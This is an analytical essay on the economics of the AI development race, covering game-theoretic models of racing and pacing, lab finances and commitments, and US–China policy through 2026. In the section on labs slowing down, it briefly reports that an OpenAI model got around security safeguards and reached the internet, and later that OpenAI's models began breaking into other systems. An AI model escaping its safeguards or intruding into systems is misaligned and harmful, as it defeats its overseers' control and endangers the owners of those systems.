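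Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, and if each expected the other to stay out, neither would build. This is a coordination game, in which a firm should stay out if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to do so. Staying out is harder to justify when there are more rivals. A firm with one rival that is 90 percent likely to stay out should also stay out. With five such rivals, the chance that all of them stay out is only 59 percent, which is below the threshold, so the firm does better to build.

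The argument assumes that another entrant does not make a disaster much more likely. A firm with an even chance of winning should enter as long as its entry does not push the chance of disaster above 40 percent. A firm with only a 10 percent chance of winning should stay out if its entry would add more than about 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Firms that are unlikely to overtake the leaders but could make them hurry therefore have the weakest case for racing.

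The loss of 300 also needs explaining, because shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. If a disaster cost a firm only 50, building AGI alone would be worth 55, and the firm would race even if it had no rivals. Building AGI alone can have a negative expected value only if the people in charge also count harm to themselves, their families or the public. A firm that counted only profits would still race, but it would not want everyone to stop.

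### Resources, mergers and commitments

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make AGI safer when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but more dangerous if the number is above it.

A likely reason is that firms' attitude to waiting depends on whether they expect to gain or lose from AGI. Firms that expect to gain spend something on speed just to have AGI sooner, though richer firms need to do this less because AGI is close anyway. A firm that expects to lose has some reason to slow down, since this delays the loss. Suppose one firm's restraint would lengthen the wait for AGI by a tenth. If AGI is ten years away, restraint delays the loss by a year. If larger budgets cut the wait to two years, the same restraint delays it by only about ten weeks, so the firm has less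 reason to hold back.

Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when many firms compete but increase it when only a few do. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

Mergers also help in the simplified example. Going from three firms to two lowers the chance of disaster from 14 to 11 percent and turns each firm's expected loss into a gain. But the surviving firms would hold more power, which matters a great deal if AGI could help its owner seize control of a country, as Katzke and Futerman fear. The model's measure of danger does not include this risk.

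A firm can also gain by committing to caution. If one of the two firms in the example commits to spending only 20 percent of its resources on speed, its rival's best response is to cut its share from 44 to 32 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 11 to 7 percent. The cautious firm wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 11 to 16, while its rival's rises to 36. The commitment must be binding, because once the rival slows down, the first firm would do better to raise its share to 39 percent.

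Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve outcomes. If a government project with the same resources as a firm joins the three-firm race and spends 20 percent of them on speed, the chance of disaster falls from 14.3 to 13.3 percent. The private firms hardly change their behaviour, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the one-in-ten chance that the public project wins. In the full model, such a project may also encourage private competitors to be more careful.

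These results could explain why AI companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm removes some of the pressure to neglect safety, so a firm can want the rule even if it would not slow down alone. Established firms could also ask for regulation to keep out newcomers, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect incumbents. A firm's public support for a rule does not show which motive the firm has.

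### When rivals make firms more careful

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every developer finishes a product and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but may cross an unknown threshold that triggers a catastrophe. The danger depends only on the least restricted product. All developers end up with the same restrictions, because one that was more careful than the rest would lose customers without making anyone safer.

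Competition still creates the danger, but two rivals are the worst case. Suppose that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and that a product 10 percent stronger than its rival has 1.33 times the rival's odds of winning. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two developers, 6.1 percent with three and about 3 percent with ten. With many competitors, a slightly stronger product is unlikely to decide who wins, but a developer that loosens its restrictions still risks being wiped out.

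The two models differ over whose recklessness matters. In the earlier example with a table of firms, a firm's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals multiply. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer endangers everyone, including itself, no matter who wins. Adding more firms is therefore more worrying if the danger comes mainly from the first AGI than if any widely used system could cause a catastrophe.

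Even in Polborn's model, newcomers can make things worse. The most reckless developer alone determines which restrictions can hold, and each new firm may be more reckless than all the existing ones. The strength of competition matters more than the number of competitors. If a 10 percent stronger product had 17 times its rival's odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe with two developers would rise from 6.7 to 42 percent.

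Competition can also reward safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a developer that sells access to its AI model to businesses that bear costs when the model is unsafe. These businesses pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. However, the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, and a bank that pays for a more reliable chatbot is not paying to protect people who never use it.

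*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait too long because it can learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. How much firms hurry depends on whether they gain more from deploying first than from watching a rival do so.

### How much faster do competing labs go?

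Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each lab uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

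AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. At full speed, half the danger comes from having a powerful system and half from each step to a stronger one. Safety research steadily lowers both, and a year of it cuts the later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, the labs keep equally valuable businesses, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times its business. A lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times each rival's odds of winning the prize.

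In Gan's model, when the labs race, each devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. The rule must bind all the labs, because one lab that slowed to this pace alone would achieve only 27 percent of the reduction in risk.

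The common rule nearly halts capability research, giving it 0.06 percent of computing power. AI still advances because computing power in the model doubles every six months, growing nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months. Labs that had almost stopped competing on capability might not keep buying chips at that rate, and the takeoff period would then last even longer.

### The contest and the ignored hazard

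The labs go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each considers only the harm its haste does to itself, ignoring the harm to the other two. Gan calls this second reason the hazard externality.

Gan measures their strength by asking how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. The gain is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period. With N labs, a racing lab accepts the delay if the reduction is at least

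Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent; κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start, 7.5 percent a month; and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one half. With three labs, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule, a month of delay does not change who wins and the labs count all the harm, so the threshold is only r, or 0.25 percent a month.

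To find out how much of the danger each force explains, Gan removes them one at a time.

| What speeds up the labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the contest between labs is removed first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start to take into account all the harm they do, the chance drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

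The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates acts as if everything it gained from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were worth three times as much. Making each lab liable for the full harm could also remove more than half of the danger, even if the prize stayed the same, so it would be misleading to say that the contest causes nine-tenths of the danger.

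### More labs in Gan's model

Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. As labs are added, each is therefore responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and has less reason to slow down.

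If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the threshold for accepting a month of delay peaks at 8.3 percent with three labs, then falls to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Individual labs may then become slightly more careful as others enter, as they do in Polborn's model. The total danger still increases in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

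### What the estimate depends on

Gan assumes that racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, then chooses the contest strength (how much a head start improves a lab's chance of commercial success) that makes this share their best choice. The contest strength is therefore not measured. At that research share, a month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent. Discounting and the ignored hazard are enough to justify refusing only a 0.75 percent reduction, so the contest has to account for the rest.

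The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be if nothing else made the labs hurry. Labs might also spend half their computing power on capability research because they think the danger is much smaller than Gan assumes, or because better AI models earn more from customers, a motive Gan leaves out. In the model, if the contest were half as strong, labs would devote 8 percent of their computing power to capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, the figures would be 95 percent and 81 percent.

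The other important input is the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. This figure, the 18 months and the three companies all come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The 75 percent is a judgement about a scenario rather than a measurement. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent chance, keeping the labs' research share at 50 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
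|---|---|---|
| Chance under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Racing is still much more dangerous than the common rule, but the difference shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. With the lower figure, the labs' rivalry for the prize no longer explains most of the difference on average, and their disregard for the harm they do to one another matters slightly more.

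If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, competition no longer explains why labs race. At 10 percent, a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percent when labs devote half their computing power to capability research. A lab would require a reduction of 0.75 percent to accept that delay even without a prize, so labs would devote more than half their computing power to capability research even with no contest. If lab leaders share the median forecasts of AI researchers, which run from 5 to 10 percent, weakening competition would do little to slow them down, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general forecasts.

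## Who sets the pace among companies, investors and governments

Models of the race depend on assumptions about what each player wants. Players' actions help test those assumptions, because what they give up for a goal shows roughly how much they value it. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a chief executive or a president can call for restraint without giving anything up.

### Commitments that make stopping expensive

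Anthropic's revenue rose from 1.1 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says* (Dina, 2026). It reported a loss of 80.7 billion for those six months of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge. In the third quarter it had revenue of 17 billion and a net loss of 23.3 billion. Its operating loss that quarter was only 567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so it was close to covering its running costs. The large reported losses are therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice to stay ahead.

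Anthropic's contracts are better evidence. In November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, the company disclosed that it had committed to 895.4 billion dollars of purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It expected to pay another 150 to 175 billion for computing power. At the third quarter's rate, 895.4 billion is about 13 years of revenue. Contracts worth 213.8 billion carry conditions or termination rights, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The other 682 billion, about ten years of revenue, is presumably much harder to cancel.

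Long contracts for computing power make it more expensive for a lab to pause training. A hypothetical lab has revenue of 6 billion dollars a month and spends 5 billion on computing power and half a billion on everything else. If it stops training new models, it needs only half its computing power but loses a tenth of its revenue. If it rents by the month, it can cut its computing bill to 2.5 billion, and its monthly profit rises from 0.5 to 2.4 billion. If it has signed long contracts, it still pays 5 billion and loses 0.1 billion a month.

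These contracts make it expensive to leave chips idle, but during a pause a lab could use the chips for safety research or to serve more customers. Lost growth would be harder to replace. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need 345 to 450 billion dollars in revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of 965 billion. Reaching that revenue from the third quarter's rate would require growth of roughly 50 to 60 percent a year. By late September Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above 2 trillion. Shareholders who had paid for such growth would lose heavily from a long pause, even if the lab could pay all its bills.

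In the RAND model, such commitments could turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they take 5 from a player's payoff whenever it paces. With a disaster cost of 20, mutual pacing then yields 55 instead of 60, while racing alone still yields 56, so each player does better by racing even if the other paces. The contracts also give rivals who read about them less reason to believe that the lab will stop.

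### How far the labs will slow down alone

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei (2026) went first with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which his only unconditional promise was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies and governments.

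A player in a coordination game would make this kind of offer, because restraint is the better choice if others join in. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that binds everyone. Slowing down alone is a better test of which game a player is in, because in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it always leaves the player worse off than racing.

Two labs have slowed down somewhat on their own. According to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety projects, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted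 the decision (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The delay probably set Anthropic back only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has shown that it will accept a small setback without waiting for its rivals, but a lab that intended to keep racing could do the same.

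In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the leading company has the most influence over how carefully others work, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In an earlier essay, from January 2026, he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

Critics suspect the simpler motive that a shared limit on the pace of development would help Anthropic keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. That cannot be the whole explanation, because labs that were behind also endorsed the idea, and a limit that preserved the existing order would hurt them. However, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that all the established labs could gain from rules that kept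 newcomers out.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day the fundraising news appeared, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by their own staff (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some months after the staff raised those concerns, OpenAI's models started to break into other systems.

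### What investors and suppliers gain

Investors' interests in the race depend on which labs they hold shares in. An investor with shares in only one lab gains when it takes customers from the others, while an investor with equal stakes in every lab gains nothing from that and has good reason to prefer a slower pace if racing endangers all the labs. Most models of the race leave out this difference.

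Investors have kept offering money despite warnings about the risks. Basu describes how Anthropic warned them in its draft prospectus that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars. They may think the danger is small, but they could also take it seriously and still buy shares. Suppose a share has an 80 percent chance of tripling in price and a 20 percent chance of becoming worthless. Its expected value is 2.4 times its current price, so a buyer who considers only money will buy it whether the bad outcome is bankruptcy or human extinction.

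Chip suppliers profit from the race itself because they sell to all the competitors. According to Parekh (2026), *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei proposed one. That position fits Nvidia's commercial interest, though Huang may also believe the danger is overstated.

### What the United States wants

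Companies may set the pace from day to day, but the American government can stop a lab when it chooses. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's.

President Trump has so far refused to slow them down. After three days of talks with President Xi Jinping in September, he said he would rather not combine efforts with China because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he added that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). At the start of October he was still resisting calls for joint safety work (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

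Trump's reasoning does not match the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a comfortable lead makes it easier to pause, but only for a leader that fears losing control of AI. Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a hoax, so he presumably puts the harm from losing control close to zero. In the model, racing is then the better choice with or without a lead. If so, stronger evidence of danger might change his policy, but news about China's progress would not.

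The size of the lead is in dispute. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years and that the American lead is far shorter. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a lead consists of, since a slightly better model does not make up for weaknesses in manufacturing, energy or alliances.

The United States does not have a single set of preferences either. In a September poll cited by KSL, 55 percent of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that heavy regulation would mean losing the race to China. Lotz expected the coming change of power in Congress to strengthen calls for restrictions.

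### Talks and chip controls in 2026

Despite Trump's refusals, the two governments kept talking. The September summit produced a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits and a plan to meet again in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the summit, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

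None of this required either country to develop AI more slowly, so it is weak evidence about whether they would. A channel for reporting incidents benefits both sides even if they keep racing. American and Soviet leaders, for example, kept a hotline while they built more missiles. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes strong joint action very difficult.

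American chip policy has both eased and restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China helped Chinese labs as well as Nvidia. In November 2026, the government closed a gap in its controls that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips in data centres outside China. A new rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

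The H200 sales suggest that commercial interests have some influence on the government's decisions. Chip controls could help the United States win the race, but they could also give it enough of a lead to slow down safely, which is why Amodei favours both strict controls and pacing. Because the controls could serve either purpose, Chinese leaders cannot easily tell whether the United States intends to race, and they may prepare for the worse possibility.

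### What China wants

China's stated policy emphasises using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI-enabled devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country can pursue these targets without building AGI first. Chinese leaders have also wanted for years to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Hagendorff (2019) mentions in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. That goal could mean many things besides AGI.

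Some Chinese companies name AGI or superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI. Liang said the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger obstacle than money. The chip shortage remains a serious constraint. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

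Xi's words about human control are no better evidence than American executives' calls for restraint. A country that is behind gains from any agreement that holds back the country ahead, so China might favour one even if its leaders saw little danger. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) correctly contrasts Trump's position with Xi's, but the difference might reflect their countries' places in the race as much as their views of the risk.

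The RAND model suggests how the two governments' aims could combine. Suppose the United States cares greatly about being first and has a racing edge of 16, while China cares more about using AI widely. Second place is then worth almost as much to China as first, so its edge is only 4. The harm from a disaster is 10 for both. The United States races whatever China does. China would pace if the United States paced, but if the United States races, China gains 4 by racing too. An observer would see both countries racing, although China would be doing so only because the United States was.

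### Does talk of a race create one?

The idea that rhetoric can start a race predates the current rivalry. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI development as one. Hagendorff drew on their work to argue that the narrative alone makes precautions less likely and discourages cooperation between research groups, because people come to see safety measures as impediments.

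Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He adds that many of the prominent people who promote the story stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

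Companies have used the story of a race between the United States and China. OpenAI argued that rules on copyrighted training material would harm the United States in this race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that race narratives also help justify projects such as Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar plan for American data centres. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

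The tables for the RAND model show when this could happen. If the disaster cost is 20, a country should pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 percent likely to do so. Suppose Chinese officials put that probability at 85 percent. Pacing is worth 54.6 to them and racing 53.6, so China paces. If months of American speeches about winning lower their estimate to 75 percent, pacing is worth 51 and racing 52. China then races, and American officials can cite its decision as proof that they were right.

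This mechanism works only in a coordination game, such as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, speeches affect the players' choices only if they change the payoffs, for example by persuading a government to drop safety rules. People who describe the race as a trust dilemma therefore have much more reason to worry about rhetoric than those who describe it as a prisoner's dilemma.

The main reply is that the contest is real, whatever people call it. *The three main doctrines* cites sources reporting that the Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment and that the Chinese government has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel warning is the stronger evidence, because it suggests that the government treats its researchers' knowledge as a matter of national security. American officials do not seem to have been repeating a sales pitch, since journalists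 who spoke to President Biden's senior advisers found them even blunter in private about keeping China from winning.

The spending figures are weaker evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh than they first appear. A trillion yuan is about 140 billion dollars, less than a sixth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend. The comparison is rough, since the payments cover different periods and purposes, but it supports his claim that the most intense competition is among American companies. Investment in AI also doesn't show that anyone is trying to build AGI first, since AI Plus requires investment too. The Chinese labs that name AGI as a goal are stronger evidence of a contest, though they are companies, not the state. The strongest evidence against him would be proof that the Chinese government was directing money and chips towards AGI at the expense of wider uses of AI.

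The United States and China each see the other as the obstacle to AI safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

### The advantages of coming second

A follower can study published research, train on the leader's outputs, and avoid experiments that failed. These advantages count against both the case for racing and the argument from rhetoric, which assume that first place is the prize. Many Chinese labs also publish their models' weights. Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

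Being second can be more profitable than being first. Suppose the leader earns 100 and the follower 60, but leading costs 50 and copying costs 5. The leader keeps 50 and the follower 55, so each would prefer the other to go first, and the race becomes a waiting game. This could explain why a government would be content to follow closely and spread the results through its economy, though it seems a poor description of the American labs, which are spending enormous sums to be first.

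Faster copying by rivals reduces the leader's reward for each advance. If a better model earns an extra 10 units of income a month until rivals match it, the advance is worth 120 units when copying takes a year and 60 when it takes six months. But faster copying also means that a leader that stops improving loses its extra income sooner, so a company with large bills may feel more pressure to release its next model.

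How much of the follower's speed comes from the leader also matters. If American labs advanced by 10 points a month and Chinese labs reproduced each advance six months later, the Chinese labs would also advance by 10 points a month, even if they could manage only 4 on their own.

| American labs' speed | Chinese labs after six months | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a month | Advance at 10 | American labs, by six months |
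| 5 points a month | Advance at 5 | American labs, by six months |
| Stopped | Advance at 4 | Chinese labs |

In this example, American labs could halve the speed of the whole race and stay in front even if China agreed to nothing. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) would be right about a complete stop but wrong about a moderate slowdown. But if Chinese labs could advance 8 points a month on their own, they would eventually overtake American labs moving at 5. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese labs could really advance on their own. Chip controls probably lower that speed, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that the November rule could lower it substantially.

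### Matching the models to the players

No single two-player game describes the whole race, because each pair of players has behaved differently.

| Players | Conduct up to December 2026 | Model that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| American labs | Ask for common limits, slow down alone only briefly | Coordination game with little trust, or a prisoner's dilemma if a pause is long |
| American and Chinese governments | Washington rejects joint restraint, Beijing endorses it in words | RAND model with different payoffs for each country |
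| American and Chinese labs | Chinese labs follow closely, release openly and need foreign chips | Leader and follower |

The first row has the best support because the labs' actions back it up as well as their statements. The second row depends heavily on Trump's own views, and a different president or Congress could change it quickly. No American government has offered a real slowdown, so the second row also depends on a guess about how Chinese leaders would respond to one.

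On this evidence, companies set the pace and the American government allows them to. The chip rule of November 2026 may provide a test. If Chinese labs fall further behind and American labs don't slow down, the American labs are mainly racing one another. If they do slow down, the rivalry between countries was driving them.

States would clearly be setting the pace if they paid for the largest training runs, kept the results secret, or ordered reluctant companies to go faster. The United States has not visibly done any of these things with its frontier labs.

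## Whether a catastrophe that hits everyone restrains the racers

Two recent models lead to opposite conclusions about whether racers hold back when a disaster would ruin all of them, whoever causes it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, the finance researcher David Tan finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on when players deploy AGI. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger can keep two competing firms to a safe pace. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens to the danger when one player holds back.

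### Why the loss cancels

In Tan's model, whichever of two players deploys AGI first pays a cost I and becomes the leader. The other becomes the follower. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. What remains is the condition

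(1 − 2S)πV > I.

If the winner gets everything (S = 0), π is 0.8 and I is 8, a player deploys whenever V exceeds 10, however large D is.

The disaster still affects whether deployment is worth it. The leader expects a gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). For the two players to expect a combined gain, V must also cover the follower's loss.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Players deploy when V exceeds | Leader expects a gain when V exceeds | Both together expect a gain when V exceeds |
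|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 85 | 160 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a loss. If V is 20 and D is 100, leading yields −12 and following yields −20, so each player would rather lead. Tripling D widens the region from 25 to 75 and does not change the decision to deploy.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't launch a first strike survives, so the disaster term appears only in its payoff from striking and doesn't cancel out. With the numbers above, a successful first strike would have to be worth more than 35 when D is 100, and more than 85 when D is 300. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore deters both sides more strongly, whereas in the AGI race catastrophe becomes "a fixed condition of the game", according to *Nuclear fallacy*,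 an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

### Warning shots

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster, comparable to Chernobyl, would frighten the racers into cooperating, though some people expect it to. Such an accident would raise everyone's estimate of D, but D cancels out.

The threat of a catastrophe that hits everyone could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Each then sees deploying first as a way to prevent a more dangerous deployment by someone else. Tan calls this added benefit the saviour premium and calculates it as D times the difference between the two chances of success. If a player thinks it has an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival has 75 percent, the premium is 5 when D is 100, and the player deploys once V exceeds 3.75 instead of 10. If an accident raises its estimate of D to 150, the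 threshold falls to about 0.6. Both players can reason this way, although at most one of them can be right about being safer.

But a warning shot could also convince players that disaster is more likely, which does matter in the model because a player whose AGI is unsafe wins no prize. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5 for both players, the threshold for deploying would rise from 10 to 16. An accident might also persuade each player that the other will now hold back, an effect that the comparison between leading and following leaves out. Tan accepts that a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

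### Liability and prize sharing

One way to change them is to penalize only the leader for deploying, so that the penalty doesn't cancel. Tan wants players to deploy only when their combined expected gain is positive, which in the example means when V exceeds 60. If the leader pays the penalty whenever its AGI proves unsafe, the penalty must be 2D, or 200, to cover the loss to both players. A smaller penalty of 50 would still raise the threshold from 10 to 22.5.

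Nobody could collect the money after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. This design needs less money than the formula suggests, because a certain loss of 40 deters a developer as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. Even so, developers could not afford the full sum for a global catastrophe, and Tan thinks liability is most useful against severe but survivable accidents. A player that expects to dominate the world might also be willing to forfeit the deposit.

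The other remedy is to share the prize. A windfall clause, which commits the winner to distribute part of its gains, would raise S. In the example, the follower must receive about 42 percent of the prize when D is 100 and 47 percent when D is 300. At 50 percent, there is no reward for being first. Rapid imitation would have a similar effect without a treaty. If a follower could capture a quarter of the value by copying the leader, the threshold would rise from 10 to 20. But the beneficiaries of a formal clause would need some way to hold the winner to it after the winner had gained overwhelming power.

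### What the cancellation takes for granted

The disaster term cancels because the follower's payoff is calculated for the case where the rival deploys. If nobody deploys, both players get 0. When V is 20 and D is 100, deploying alone yields −12, so a player that expects its rival to wait should wait too. Players that expect each other to deploy are in the same trap as the firms that race at a loss, and a credible agreement to wait would free them from it.

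Tan gives a similar explanation for the difference from the RAND model. Countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while Tan's players are already racing and take their rival's acceleration as given. This assumption reasonably describes a player who is sure the other will not stop, but a model built on it cannot show that restraint would fail if both players were willing to stop.

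The size of the disaster matters whenever holding back delays deployment. In Tan's model, safety research makes AGI safer over time, but the payoffs compare leading and following at the same date. In practice, a rival might need another six months. Suppose research has reduced the chance of disaster to about 20 percent after four years and would reduce it to 16.5 percent after four and a half. A player who lets the rival go first then lowers the danger by 3.7 percentage points. If the prize, V, is 20, that reduction is worth giving up the whole prize once the size of the disaster, D, exceeds about 218.

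### When danger sustains a safe pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Speed ranges from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of catastrophe, which can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

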